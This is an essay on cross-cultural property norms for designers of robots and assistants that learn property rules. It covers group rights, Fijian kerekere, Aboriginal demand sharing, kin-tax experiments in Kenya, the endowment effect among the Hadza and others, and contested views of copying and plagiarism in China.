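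Hearings of this kind can also reveal norms that observers miss. Annette Hamilton wrote in another comment on Cashdan's article, a decade before *Mabo*, that anthropologists were having to reconsider what they thought they knew because of Aboriginal testimony in land-claim courts. Cashdan agreed that cross-examination seemed to produce excellent evidence, but expected people's interests to influence what they said in court, as they do in interviews.

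Official recognition can distort the customs it is meant to protect. Robinson and Flintan, in *Can formalisation of pastoral land tenure overcome its paradoxes?*, argue that current legal models of shared property in East Africa poorly suit herders' needs. Herders often care more about flexible access than about firm boundaries. A law that requires a group to have fixed membership and mapped boundaries could give it grounds to turn away visitors whom its customs would have admitted.

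### Group, right and role

Suppose again that a grandfather bought the outboard motor for all his descendants. Any of them may fish with it, the one who stores it decides whose turn it is, and nobody may sell it unless all the adults agree. A system like the one on the Baxter robot, which links people to objects as owners, can't represent this. If it links the motor to every descendant, a rule that owners may sell their things would let any of them sell it. If it links the motor only to the person who stores it, it would classify a cousin's turn as theft.

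Probabilities do not solve the problem, because a cousin who certainly may use the motor and certainly may not sell it differs from a cousin who has a 50% chance of owning it. With three separate rights (to use a thing, to admit others to it and to transfer it), a person can hold any of 2³ = 8 combinations, but a link labelled only "owner" or "not owner" can distinguish just two cases.

The missing relation is a triple of group, right and role. For the motor, the triples would be:

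- (descendants, use, any member)
- (descendants, allocate turns, keeper)
- (descendants, sell, all adults together)

A person *p* has right *r* over a thing if the thing's record contains a triple (*G*, *r*, *q*) and *p* fills role *q* in group *G*. When the role is "all adults together", the adults have the right only jointly. An individual owner is a group of one. When a child is born into a family, the system only needs to add the child to the group, without changing any object's record.

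The same notation can describe how the G/wi admit visitors. A band's land would have the triples (band, forage, member) and (band, forage, guest), and the band as a whole would have the right to make someone a guest. Permission gives the visitor a role but doesn't change who owns the land. Under open access, anyone may forage, and no group has the right to admit or refuse them.

Triples still leave out conditions, such as the season, that a system would need to attach to some rights. At Elem, the right to hunt on a family's tract did not apply during the acorn harvest. A system would also struggle to learn rarely used rights by watching, since a family might use a motor for 20 years without ever selling it. If a robot asked the descendants whose motor it was, each might truthfully answer "ours". It would learn more by asking who would have to agree to a sale.

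## Borrowing and the claims of relatives

A cousin who has no share in a motor may still have a claim to borrow it. Borrowing customs differ on whether he must ask first, whether the holder may refuse, whether he must return the same item, and when a loan becomes a gift.

The cousin's fishing trip combines two kinds of loan. He can return the motor, but he can only replace the fuel he burned. Roman law treated these as separate contracts. Someone who borrowed a tool had to give back that tool, while someone who borrowed grain or money became its owner and owed the same amount. Other customs are much less specific about what the borrower owes and when. If relatives expect some kind of help later, a learned property model that counts only replaced fuel as repayment might record a theft or a gift when the family sees a debt.

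### Asking relatives in Fiji

Kerekere is a Fijian custom of asking relatives for goods or services. Early writers often called it begging. In *Kerekere and Indigenous Social Entrepreneurship*, Farrelly and Vudiniabola (2013) prefer the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's description of it as requests between kin. Other Pacific peoples have similar customs, such as *bubuti* in Kiribati.

Under the Fijian custom of kerekere, it is shameful to ask someone who isn't a relative. Refusing a proper request is also shameful, according to Indian Weekender's *‘Kerekere’ bad for Fijian business, says Professor* (2009). A relative can still say no, but others may then refuse them when they need help. People who give expect some return, though usually not a particular item by a set date. Farrelly and Vudiniabola add that a request can pass through several stages, and that the outcome at each depends heavily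 on the context.

Scholars disagree about how old kerekere is. Sahlins thought it continued a practice from before colonial rule, while Nicholas Thomas and others argued that it did not exist then. The custom has also varied within Fiji. An economic study published in 1964 found it unimportant around Sigatoka, and a later writer complained that poverty had produced a debased version in which anyone asks anyone. A model that stored one kerekere rule for all Fijians would be wrong in some places.

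### The treasurer's cash box

Outsiders have long blamed kerekere for holding back Fijian businesses. A colonial commission reported in 1960 that "predatory relatives" could ruin an energetic man. The Fijian Affairs Act forbids kerekere for anything worth more than 50 cents, a ban that Fijians consistently ignore. More recently, the economist Ron Duncan has argued that the custom makes village farming businesses hard to sustain, and another researcher reported in 2004 that family demands had forced some shops in towns to close.

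Kerekere's defenders reply that these critics consider only its drawbacks. A study of women with very small businesses found that meeting requests strained each woman's assets but gave her a claim to help later. Farrelly and Vudiniabola also point out that Fijian firms that succeed while meeting their obligations get little attention. Vunibola (2020), in *‘E da dravudravua e na dela ni noda vutuni-i-yau’*, studied how Fijian communities develop successful businesses that support community practices and keep control of customary land.

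Farrelly's fieldwork on the island of Taveuni is more informative than the general argument because it follows particular businesses over time. Farrelly spent nine months in 2004 among villages that run tourism projects in the Boumā National Heritage Park. At one project, the Vidawa forest walk, relatives regularly asked the treasurer for money, and he almost always gave it to them until none was left. By 2006, the managers had set aside a budget for these requests and asked relatives to repay the project in taro tops, which it planted and later harvested.

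In the village of Lavena, a manager tried to protect the business by asking relatives to wait until the end of the year. The community made him step down, complaining that he hadn't consulted them. The project later redefined requests as loans and refused anyone who couldn't show they could repay. This protected the accounts but excluded the people with the least, who might need help most.

Kerekere can drain a business, but a business can limit it without rejecting it. These are only a few projects in one park, but they suggest that a limit is easier to keep if relatives have agreed to it. Farrelly's interviews also show that a gift reveals little about the giver's opinion. One man involved in the Lavena project said that kerekere had no place in a tourism business. Yet he had taken money from the project himself, and when relatives promised to repay him, he told them the money was a gift.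 A former manager advised his successors to grant requests even when they disagreed, because the help would come back in other ways.

### Trucks and cash in Aboriginal Australia

Demand sharing continued after Aboriginal Australians began to use money. Nicolas Peterson describes a domestic moral economy in which people put resources into relationships with kin rather than building up wealth. They spend much of the cash on vehicles. The National Museum of Australia's *Mutukayi motor cars and Papunya painting* describes how painters at Papunya, in central Australia, used their paintings to fund vehicles from very early in the art movement there.

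A truck is harder to share than an antelope. Its owner can't divide it into portions, or hide part of it the way someone might hide a second pouch of tobacco. Each trip also uses fuel and wears the engine, so an owner who always agrees to lend it may soon have a truck that doesn't run.

*Burning the truck and holding the country* (Myers 1990) examines property and identity together among the Pintupi, an Aboriginal people of the Western Desert. Glaskin (2012) summarises Myers's earlier account, which describes a tension in Pintupi life between autonomy and relatedness. People express relatedness by sharing and by standing by kin in conflicts, and their sense of self depends heavily on an identity shared with others. On this view, refusing a relative the use of a truck can seem to deny the relationship, but an owner who never refuses has little control over his own life. Glaskin describes a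 man who was avoiding close kin but plainly needed to stay connected to them.

It may also be impossible to list in advance who has a claim on the truck. Dousset (2013) uses vehicles as an example of how Western Desert people apply the word *walytja*, or family, and argues that the word marks a way to include others. The triples in the last section could record that any family member may ask for the truck, but the system would still need up-to-date information about whom the owner treats as family.

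Aboriginal people often call unwelcome pressure for money or goods "humbugging". The complaint shows that people who accept a duty to share can still think some requests go too far. In 2007, the Australian government gave protection from humbugging as one reason for income management in the Northern Territory. The policy set aside half of residents' welfare payments in designated Aboriginal communities for food and other essentials. Altman traces how the concept of demand sharing moved from anthropology into public policy of this kind.

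The policy gave people an excuse relatives could not easily argue with, since the money was out of reach. But it applied to everyone in those communities, including people who had never complained and wanted to be generous. It also did not remove the obligation to share, because relatives can ask for food as well as cash. Some people's complaints about some requests are weak evidence that a whole community wants to stop sharing.

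### What people pay to look poorer

Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, measured how much people would give up to avoid their relatives' claims, which complaints don't show. They ran an experiment in 26 rural communities in western Kenya, with an average of 83 people at each session. Each participant privately received either 80 or 180 shillings (about $1.05 or $2.35) and divided it between savings and a risky investment. The investment paid back five times the stake if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails.

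Some participants could keep their results private. Others had to announce to the whole session how much they had invested and whether they had won. A third group could avoid the announcement by paying a randomly set price between 10 and 60 shillings. Nobody announced their savings, so a person who had received 180 shillings could invest 80 or less and pass as someone who had received only 80.

This disguise usually cost money. For someone with 180 shillings, the average payouts from investing 100 and 80 are

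80 + ½ × 5 × 100 = 330 shillings

100 + ½ × 5 × 80 = 300 shillings

Women who received the larger sum were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less when others would hear the result. For women with close relatives at the session, the difference was about 42 points. A husband's presence had no detectable effect, which suggests that the women were not mainly hiding money from their husbands.

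Men did not change their investments in this way, but they were about as willing as women to pay to avoid the announcement, which suggests that they also had something to hide. Jakiela and Ozier suggest that men may not have realised that a small investment would disguise how much they had received. Of the 627 people who could afford to avoid the announcement, 190 did so, paying an average of 29 shillings, or about 15% of their earnings.

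To estimate the pressure behind these choices, Jakiela and Ozier assumed that a person must hand over a fraction τ of any income that others can see. Someone with *z* shillings of visible income would then gain by paying a price *p* to hide it if

τ > p / z

If the "kin tax" τ is 4% and the visible income is 400 shillings, for example, hiding it is worth up to 16 shillings. The estimated tax was 4.3% for women with no close relatives present and 8.0% for women with relatives there. For men it was between 2% and 3%, and only marginally significant.

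These rates are much lower than the 15% that people who bought privacy actually gave up. In the model, this gap comes from random variation in people's choices. But the model assigns the same rate to everyone in a group, so it can't rule out that a few people face heavy demands while most face hardly any. If so, a learner that relied on the 4% average would be wrong about almost everyone.

Fear of public attention is another possible explanation. Participants could avoid speaking in public by having a researcher make the announcement for them. When Jakiela and Ozier added to their model a separate term for the dislike of having one's results announced, the estimate for women was very close to zero.

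Even small claims by relatives might discourage people from starting businesses. In a simulation based on the women's choices, the share who became entrepreneurs fell from about 60% to 44% when relatives took 8% of business income, averaged over a range of possible returns. The effect almost disappeared when businesses were very profitable. The simulation assumes that relatives claim a share of all business income, so it would overstate the harm if they asked only for a share of the profit.

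In Cameroon, people seem to use debt for the same purpose. Baland, Guirkinger and Mali (2011), in *Pretending to Be Poor*, examined loans from credit cooperatives and found that 19% went to members who had enough savings in the same cooperative to cover them. These members paid net interest of about 24% a year. In interviews, members explained that borrowing leads friends and relatives to think they have no savings to spare.

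Borrowing can work as a signal of poverty because most borrowers aren't pretending to be poor. About four in five loans were not fully covered by the borrower's savings, so a relative who sees a loan has some reason to think money is short. If everyone with savings borrowed to look poor, relatives would learn to ignore the debt.

The Cameroonian evidence on motives is weaker than the Kenyan evidence, because nobody varied whether relatives could see the loans. Bellemare, an economist, finds the interviews convincing but notes that they can't rule out mental accounting, in which people treat their savings as money they must not touch. The lending rules suggest another motive. *Pretending to be poor* reports that members could borrow only up to three to five times their savings, so spending their savings would also reduce how much they could borrow later.

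### Insurance that people try to avoid paying for

Someone can value a sharing rule and still try to avoid giving when their turn comes, so these studies do not show that people resent their relatives' claims or want to be free of them.

Suppose two relatives each have an even chance of earning 16 units this year and otherwise earn nothing, and their luck is independent. As in the tolerated theft example, the value of an amount is its square root. On their own, each can expect a value of ½ × √16 = 2. If they agree to pool what they earn and split it equally, each can expect

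¼ × √16 + ½ × √8 + ¼ × √0 ≈ 2.41

Both would therefore accept the agreement before the year began. But if one then earns 16 and the other earns nothing, the one who earned 16 gets a value of 4 by hiding the money and 2.83 by sharing it. So a person could sincerely support the agreement at the start of the year and later hide money to avoid sharing it.

The Kenyan participants knew how much they had received before they invested, and they decided whether to pay for privacy after seeing how the coin landed. Their choices show that many people wanted to escape a claim on money they already had, but not whether they would prefer to live in a village without such claims. Jakiela and Ozier deliberately gave participants little opportunity to pool risk, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of sharing better than its benefits.

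Other evidence suggests that the benefits are real. In western Cameroon, Baland, Bonjean and colleagues, in *The Economic Consequences of Mutual Help in Extended Families*, found that most transfers followed a pattern across people's lives, in which older siblings supported younger ones early on and the younger ones later helped when the older siblings had children.

But describing these arrangements as insurance can make them sound more voluntary than they are. An ordinary policyholder can compare prices and cancel, whereas a relative who stops giving may lose their standing in the family as well as the insurance. A Lavena manager can lose his post for delaying payments, so the fact that others keep paying is weak evidence that they think the terms are fair.

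Comparisons between villages don't settle the matter either. In the Kenyan communities where women hid more income, households owned less, and people were less likely to have skilled or formal jobs or to use fertiliser. Pressure to share may have discouraged investment there, or people in the poorest villages may depend most on sharing and so enforce it most strictly.

On balance, relatives keep these norms going partly because sharing insures them against bad years, and individuals evade the norms because of the pressure to give. The share of people who would abolish the norms is unknown. A better test would let people choose privately between sharing arrangements before they knew who would have a good year.

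### Giving in public and consenting in private

A system that watched the Vidawa treasurer grant one request after another could correctly predict that he would grant the next, but it should not infer that he wanted to. A system could also make the opposite error. It might conclude from the bank records of Cameroonian borrowers that they recognised no duty to help anyone, although people who recognised no such duty would have had less reason to pay for an excuse.

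A learned property model therefore needs separate estimates of what relatives expect a person to give and what that person would choose if relatives could not find out. More observations of public giving improve only the first estimate. Comparing what people do when relatives can and cannot see them, as Jakiela and Ozier did, gives some information about the second. But private choices partly reflect self-interest, as with the Hadza tokens, so the model's designers would also have to ask people what they think the rule should be.

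A household robot should not run this comparison itself by revealing its owner's money. Nearly a third of the Kenyans who could afford to prevent that exposure paid to do so. The robot could ask the owner in private, as long as relatives can't hear the question or later read the answer. If the whole family uses the device, the owner may give it the same polite answer they would give the family.

The distinction also affects what an assistant may do with an accurate prediction. Suppose an assistant keeps the accounts of the man in Lavena who tells his relatives that his money is a gift. If it pays a cousin automatically because the man has always paid before, he loses the chance to give less or to suggest repayment in taro tops. If it refuses because he once complained about such requests, it could damage a relationship he wants to keep. The assistant should ask him each time, or follow a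 limit he has set, and let him decide how to explain the answer to his cousin.

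## Attachment to possessions and exposure to markets

People often become less willing to part with a thing simply because they have it. Economists call this the endowment effect, and its strength varies between societies and even with who proposes a swap. An assistant that can't ask its owner about every request might therefore misjudge what he would mind losing if it relies on the price he would sell a thing for or whether he would swap it.

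### A mug or a bar of chocolate

The best-known demonstration of the endowment effect is an experiment that the economist Jack Knetsch published in 1989. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) describes how Knetsch gave each person in one group a coffee mug and later offered to exchange it for a chocolate bar. People in a second group received the chocolate and could exchange it for the mug. In both groups, about 90% kept what they had. When a third group chose between the two, about half took each.

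Such a preference for keeping things is easy to detect because the expected result doesn't depend on which item is more popular. Suppose a share *m* of people prefer the mug, and a random half of everyone starts with it. Those who start with the mug should trade if they prefer chocolate, and those who start with chocolate should trade if they prefer the mug, so the share who trade should be

½(1 − m) + ½m = ½

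A trading rate well below 50% therefore suggests that having the item changed people's choices.

Researchers also measure the effect with prices. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* recounts that Richard Thaler, who coined the term "endowment effect", gave mugs to half the students in a class and let them trade with their classmates. The owners sold few mugs because they asked for more than the others would pay. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that the pain of losing something is greater than the pleasure of gaining it.

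### Biscuits and lighters around Lake Eyasi

Apicella and colleagues wanted to know whether people who own little and rarely buy or sell show the effect. They studied the Hadza, who own only what they can carry and among whom anyone with two knives can expect to be asked for one. Some Hadza camps are near the village of Mangola, north-east of Lake Eyasi. About one car of tourists a week came there in the high season of 1995, and 10 to 20 a week came in 2010. Hadza there sell bows and arrows to visitors and buy food and alcohol in the village. Camps on the other sides of the lake can take days to find, and tourists rarely reach them.

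The participants were 91 Hadza adults from eight camps, 46 of them near Mangola and 45 in the isolated areas. Each person received a packet of biscuits and could exchange it for another flavour, then received a lighter and could exchange it for another colour. In some camps, Apicella put the item in the person's hand before offering the exchange. In others, both items lay on the ground, a coin flip decided which one was the person's, and nobody touched either until the person had chosen. Earlier work had suggested that the endowment effect might result from holding the item, or from suspecting that the experimenter had picked the better one for them.

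People in the isolated camps traded 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half, while people near Mangola traded only 25% of the time. The *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013) breaks these rates down.

| Item and procedure | Isolated camps | Camps near Mangola |
|---|---|---|
| Biscuits, handed over | 55% | 21% |
| Biscuits, coin flip | 56% | 27% |
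| Lighters, handed over | 62% | 33% |
| Lighters, coin flip | 31% | 18% |

The procedure does not seem to explain the gap, which was about 32 percentage points when Apicella handed over the items and 21 points with the coin flip. The oddly low 31% trading rate for lighters in isolated camps comes from just 16 people and is probably due to chance, since the same people traded their biscuits 56% of the time.

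Hadza who were more attached to their things might have moved to Mangola. But isolated Hadza traded about half the time, so migration could explain the gap only if nearly everyone with that attachment had left. Migrants would also have left friends and relatives behind, yet only 3.8% of the social ties that Apicella and colleagues examined linked the camps near Mangola with those west of the lake.

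Another possibility is that people near Mangola knew the items better, but the village's stalls sold neither the lighters nor these biscuits. Isolated Hadza were also more likely to have come across lighters, which are durable, than biscuits, yet their trading rates for the two did not differ overall. Trading also did not depend on a camp's distance from the village once the researchers controlled for region.

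Given these checks, the two groups probably differ, but the comparison includes only eight camps. When the researchers allowed for distance as well as region, the estimated gap stayed at about 29 points but was only marginally significant. The items were also nearly identical. A person who doesn't care whether a lighter is red or blue loses nothing by keeping the one they have, so even a slight reason to say no could produce a low trading rate. The 25% trading rate therefore doesn't show that Hadza near Mangola were strongly attached to their lighters.

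### What exposure might have changed

Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that markets cause the endowment effect. The Hadza near Mangola had bought and sold more, but they had also encountered new goods, worked for pay and watched Westerners deal with one another, and the data can't separate these influences.

Another possibility, reported by Penn Today, the news site of Apicella's university, is that both groups have the tendency but social pressure suppresses it in the more communal camps. The sharing rules can't have done this directly, because participants chose in private and a neighbour could ask for either packet of biscuits just as easily, so trading didn't help anyone follow the rules. But people who expect to give away most of what they have may not bother to get attached to it. Their attachment would then be weak because of a sharing norm, rather than because they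 don't care about their things.

Baratgin, Godin and Jamet (2022), in *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect*, propose that the experiment measures manners around gifts. In France, participants may take the object they receive from the experimenter as a present, and swapping a present suggests that they didn't like it. Among the Kanak, the indigenous people of New Caledonia, a gift begins or continues a series of exchanges, so an offer to swap is not unusual. Most Kanak also know French manners, so the same person could follow either custom.

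Baratgin and colleagues repeated Knetsch's experiment with 90 French and 270 Kanak adults. In each version, 30 people chose freely between two items, and 60 received one of them and could later exchange it for the other. When a French experimenter offered pens and sweets at a training centre, 10 of the 60 French participants traded, as did 11 of the 60 Kanak participants. When a Kanak experimenter made the same offer in a Kanak language at a similar centre, 30 of 60 Kanak participants traded. In Kanak villages, where the items were woven mats and fruit-tree seedlings, 27 of 60 traded.

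The researchers assigned the Kanak participants to these versions at random, so lifetime experience of markets can't explain the difference. The language and the experimenter changed together, so it is unclear which mattered. Either way, an assistant would record a strong attachment to a pen if it spoke French to these people, and none if it spoke their own language.

Baratgin and colleagues suggest that the Hadza near Mangola had likewise learned how Westerners expect people to treat a gift. This is plausible because Apicella ran the experiment on the last day in each camp, while handing out farewell presents such as knives and pots, and told each participant, "This is a gift for you."

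### Farmers who trade more when they are hungry

Nobody appears to have repeated the Hadza experiment, either with other Hadza or by comparing isolated and connected camps of another foraging people. The closest large study, *Poor and Rational* (Fehr, Fink and Jack, 2020), analysed 5,842 decisions by 3,059 farmers in eastern Zambia. Each farmer received an everyday item, such as washing powder, as payment for answering a survey. They could usually exchange it for something of similar value, such as salt, but only 35% did.

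Politeness explains little of the farmers' reluctance to trade. They traded no more often when the interviewer asked for the exchange as a favour, or when they watched a random draw decide which item they got. Those who cared most about appearing well behaved traded no less than the others. Politeness may matter more when the item is a gift than when it is payment for answering an hour or two of questions.

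Fehr and colleagues also found no clear effect of markets. Farmers in villages far from a market or bus route traded at most 2.5 percentage points more often, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and taking part in earlier rounds had no effect. This counts against a simple rule that more contact with markets means more attachment, as does research on American sports card dealers, who have a great deal of market experience and little or no endowment effect. The farmer study doesn't refute the Hadza result, because even its most remote participants handled money and bought household goods, so few if any were as isolated as the Hadza west of the lake.

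Hardship made a clearer difference. Farmers were 7 to 12 percentage points more likely to trade in the months before harvest, when food runs short, than just after harvest. Households that had received a loan of maize or cash two or three weeks earlier were about 18 points less likely to trade than households without one. Trading also rose by about 10 points when the choice was between a solar lamp and its value in cash, about $14. Fehr and colleagues think people consider an exchange more carefully when more depends on it.

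Scarcity might also have contributed to the difference between Hadza camps, since tour companies pay the camps near Mangola. But it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scarcity may make people think more carefully about trades, which helps them choose between a lamp and cash but would hardly help them choose between two flavours of biscuit they had never tasted.

### Differences between students, and between strangers

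Exposure to markets can't be the only cultural influence, because the effect also differs between groups of students in rich countries. At an American university, European American students who owned a mug wanted $5.02 for it on average, and those without one would pay $1.78. Among Asian and Asian American students, the figures were $4.68 and $3.08, so the gap was about half as large. A similar experiment with chocolates in Canada also found a smaller gap among students of East Asian descent.

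These experiments tested the idea that people who think highly of themselves also think highly of what is theirs, and that Western cultures encourage this more. Researchers asked Canadian and Japanese students to write about why a mug was personally important to them. Canadian owners then asked for C$3.16 more than buyers offered, while Japanese owners asked for slightly less. When students wrote instead that the mug meant little to them, the two groups no longer differed reliably. *The relationship between endowment and ownership effects in memory across cultures* (Collard, Walford and colleagues, 2020) used another method and found an endowment effect in British participants but none in Japanese ones.

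A smaller endowment effect doesn't always mean that owners care less about what they own. With the American mugs, owners in the two groups asked for nearly the same amount, and the groups differed mostly in what buyers would pay. Owners' prices differed more for the Canadian chocolates.

Nor does it mean they are more generous. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza camps to a town in Missouri. It measures market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought, which was 0% for the Hadza and 100% in Missouri. Participants played the Dictator and Ultimatum Games, and a third game in which an onlooker could pay to punish someone who offered too little.

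In all three games, people in communities more integrated into markets offered strangers more. People in a community that bought 20 percentage points more of its food offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the stake, depending on the game. Across the 15 populations, the correlation between market integration and offers in the Dictator Game was 0.72. Two peoples in Papua New Guinea didn't fit the pattern. The Au, for example, bought about 1% of their food but made fairly high offers.

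Henrich and the other researchers argue that large societies developed norms of fairness that allow strangers to trade. Their comparison can't prove this because market integration wasn't randomly assigned, although the result held when they controlled for income, wealth, education and other differences. Contact with markets seems to go with larger gifts to strangers across these populations, and with a greater tendency among the Hadza to keep things. A learned property model therefore shouldn't place societies on a single scale from sharing everything to clinging to possessions.

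### Why a low price is not permission

Suppose a robot must estimate how much harm it would do by taking someone's outboard motor, and it uses the lowest price the owner would accept. This price depends on how much the owner needs money as well as on how much he needs the motor. Roughly,

selling price = loss from being without the motor ÷ value of an extra dollar to the owner

Two fishermen might each lose 60 units of wellbeing without their motors. An extra dollar is worth 0.1 units to the first and 0.3 to the second, who is poorer, so the first would ask $600 for his motor and the second $200. The robot would conclude from these prices that taking the poorer man's motor does a third as much harm, although both men would lose the same amount of wellbeing. Willingness to swap could mislead it in the same way, since the Zambian farmers traded most readily when they had least to spare.

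High asking prices can also be a misleading sign of attachment. In *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, Weaver and Frederick argue that owners are often reluctant to trade because the terms look bad compared with a price they have in mind, rather than because parting with the thing would be painful. A fisherman who knows that motors sell for $600 might refuse $400 for one he hardly uses.

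Even a perfect measure of people's attachment to an object would not show who has a right to it. A Hadza woman who swaps her lighter has agreed to give it up, but her willingness to trade doesn't show whether others may take it without asking. A model that treated weak attachment as a weak right would give the least protection to people who are easygoing, polite or poor.

Reluctance to part with something doesn't prove ownership either, because people can become attached to things they don't own. Da Silva, Moreira and Da Costa (2014), in *Preschoolers and the Endowment Effect*, found that Brazilian preschoolers usually kept their own toys when offered similar ones. They report that children, like adults, seem to respond to physical possession more than to ownership. If so, a robot that treated reluctance as a sign of ownership would favour whoever had the motor, even a cousin who had borrowed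 it.

An owner's reluctance to give things up is more useful to a robot once it knows that it has permission. If the owner asks it to clear out his shed, the robot could set aside the things he hesitated to part with and check with him before throwing them away.

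## Copying, authorship and control of knowledge

Unlike taking someone's motor, copying a singer's song doesn't deprive the singer of it. If copying is wrong, it must be for some other reason.

People often confuse plagiarism with copyright infringement. Plagiarism is presenting someone else's work as one's own, which deprives the author of credit and misleads the reader. Copyright infringement is reproducing a protected work without the rights holder's permission. A student who hands in a page of Confucius as her own plagiarises but infringes no copyright. A stallholder who sells photocopied novels without permission infringes copyright, but this isn't plagiarism if the novelist's name is on the cover. Some communities also object to copying on a third ground, that a picture or song belongs to a group and its author may not let strangers copy it without the group's consent.

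### What children think of a copycat

In the University of Washington's *No one likes a copycat no matter where you live* (2014), the psychologists Yang, Shaw, Garduno and Olson tested children aged three to six in the United States, Mexico and China. They chose these countries because their intellectual property laws differ. The United States has strong protections, China had no patent law until 1984, and Mexico falls in between.

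Each child watched three 30-second videos in their own language. In each video, one puppet looked at what another was drawing, then drew either an identical picture, a picture on the same theme with different colours and shapes, or something completely different. The child rated how good or bad the puppets were.

Five- and six-year-olds in the United States, Mexico and China gave negative ratings to a puppet that copied a drawing. Younger children's ratings varied more by country. Mexican three- and four-year-olds already preferred the puppet that drew something original, while American and Chinese children of that age hardly distinguished between the two. The youngest Chinese children rated an exact copier above a puppet that drew something similar. Olson suggests that small children may find copying confusing because adults sometimes ask for new ideas and sometimes want an exact copy, as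 when teaching the letter A.

These results don't match the countries' laws. If legal protection shaped the children's views, the American preschoolers should have objected to copying before the Mexican ones did.

An earlier study, *'No fair, copycat!'*, found that children aged 7, 9 and 11, as well as adults, liked someone who plagiarised a drawing less than someone who drew an identical picture by chance. The pictures looked the same, so participants were judging how each one came about.

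But children's agreement about a puppet that peeks at another's drawing covers only a small part of the subject. Nobody in the videos sold the copy, asked for permission or copied a design that had been in a family for generations. Children who agree that the copier was bad might still disagree about photocopying a textbook.

### Did imperial China have copyright?

Alford (1995), in *To Steal a Book Is an Elegant Offense*, asks why China, which produced so many inventions and so much art so early, was so late to protect them by law. In *Don't Stop Thinking About... Yesterday*, an essay adapted from the book, he argues that imperial China restricted copying but never developed a counterpart to intellectual property, because the restrictions served the state rather than authors.

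A decree of 835 banned unauthorised copies of calendars and almanacs. The emperor claimed to link human and natural events, so he wanted control over astronomy. From 1009, private printers had to submit books to officials before publication. Printing an ordinary book without approval could bring a hundred blows with a heavy bamboo rod, and copying astronomical charts could bring exile to a distant border region.

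Authors and printers had much weaker protection. According to a notice in a twelfth-century history book, the family of Secretary Cheng had registered it and nobody could reprint it, but the law set no penalty for reprinting. Local officials sometimes helped. In 1856, magistrates near Shanghai ordered people to stop imitating certain producers' marked silk. According to Alford, such officials were preventing deception and keeping the peace, and the producers had no right they could enforce across China or against the state.

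Alford acknowledges that European rulers also began by regulating printing to suppress dangerous ideas. In his view, Europe diverged in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when Europeans developed the idea that authors and inventors owned their creations.

Alford argues that economic factors, including a small reading public, partly explain why this did not happen in China, but that political culture explains more. Rulers had a parental duty to decide which ideas people should encounter. Confucian thought also held that people became good by engaging with the past, so writers and painters needed to be free to use earlier work. When someone suggested that the painter Shen Zhou (1427–1509) stop people forging his paintings, he reportedly asked why he should begrudge the forgers any help his small efforts gave them.

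The legal historian Ken Shao disputes much of this. He re-examined the Chinese record in *Alien to Copyright?* (2005) and argued in a later article, *The Promotion of Learning in Chinese History*, that copyright protection emerged alongside commercial publishing in the eleventh century. Publishers printed notices against copying and asked officials to enforce them. By the sixteenth century, the town of Jianyang had more than a hundred publishing houses. One of its best-known publishers, Yu Xiangdou, complained about how much he had invested in his novels and called those who pirated them scoundrels.

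Shao thinks China had copyright but lacked monopoly. In England, the members of one London guild controlled the printing of everything from the Bible to almanacs, while in China anyone could usually print an ancient book. An authoritative dictionary of sounds, for instance, had at least six editions in one city in under a hundred years. Shao also questions the claim that there were too few readers. Even if only 20% of China's 374 million people could read around 1910, there would have been about 75 million readers.

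Some of Shao's evidence is weaker than it looks. The earliest lawsuit he cites, from the twelfth century, concerned a publisher who had falsely put the scholar Fan Jun's name on a book. Officials destroyed the printing blocks, which shows that an author could protect his name but doesn't show that he could control copies of his work. Yu's complaint about pirates is more relevant, but it doesn't show that Yu had a right against them.

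The two scholars agree on many of the facts, including the notices and appeals to officials, and disagree mostly about whether such patchy protection should count as copyright. Either way, the record doesn't support a single Chinese attitude to copying. Yu Xiangdou hated it, Shen Zhou tolerated it, and Alford himself notes that the suggestion made to Shen Zhou implies some people were concerned about it.

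American history is another reason not to infer attitudes from law. For much of the nineteenth century, American publishers sold pirated editions of Charles Dickens. *A Christmas Carol* cost as little as six cents in the United States, compared with the equivalent of $2.50 in Britain. The two countries shared a language and much of their literary tradition, so a deep cultural difference is unlikely to explain the piracy. American readers simply gained from cheap foreign books. On a page published by Bowdoin College, the economic historian Zorina Khan argues that Chinese attitudes to intellectual property have been as utilitarian as American ones over the past two centuries.

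### Do some cultures accept plagiarism?

People in a country without a copyright law can still think it dishonest to put their name on someone else's essay, so the lack of a law does not show that their culture accepts plagiarism. Teachers often hear that students from certain countries plagiarise because their cultures accept it. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software, makes a version of this claim on its website, where it states that some cultures have no formalised understanding of plagiarism and gives Eritrea's lack of copyright protection as an example.

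*Perceptions of plagiarism by biomedical researchers* reports a survey that asked researchers in Europe and China which practices they considered plagiarism. Copying text without crediting the source counted as plagiarism for 98.7% of the Europeans and 93.6% of the Chinese. The difference is only five percentage points, although the Chinese researchers were about five times as likely not to count it as plagiarism. A randomly chosen Chinese respondent would agree with a randomly chosen European 92% of the time, and with another Chinese respondent 88% of the time.

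The researchers disagreed much more about ideas. Only about two-thirds thought that using someone else's ideas without credit was plagiarism, and the two regions did not differ on this. They did not differ reliably on copied images either.

Europeans also differ among themselves. *Do biomedical researchers differ in their perceptions of plagiarism across Europe?* found that Chinese researchers' answers differed more from those of Nordic researchers than from those of other Europeans. Chinese researchers were less likely than those in most of Europe to count improper referencing as plagiarism, but more likely than southern Europeans to object to using text with permission but without attribution.

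Biomedical researchers are unusual because many publish in the same international journals and must learn the same rules. Their answers may also reflect what they think journal editors want. So the surveys are evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers as a whole accept plagiarism, but weaker evidence about Chinese students and no evidence about Eritreans.

What people copy is an even poorer guide to what they think is right, because copying also depends on income, law enforcement and schooling. Alford wrote in 1993 that law teachers in China typically lived on less than $50 a month, while a single American law book typically cost more than that. A teacher who used a pirated copy might still have thought that the author deserved to be paid. Khan points out that China's 1910 copyright code was not enforced, so people could ignore it with little risk.

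Schooling could explain some of the difference over referencing, since people have to learn when to use quotation marks. In the survey, respondents in Europe and China also seemed to differ over summarising someone's work without credit, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for demographic variables.

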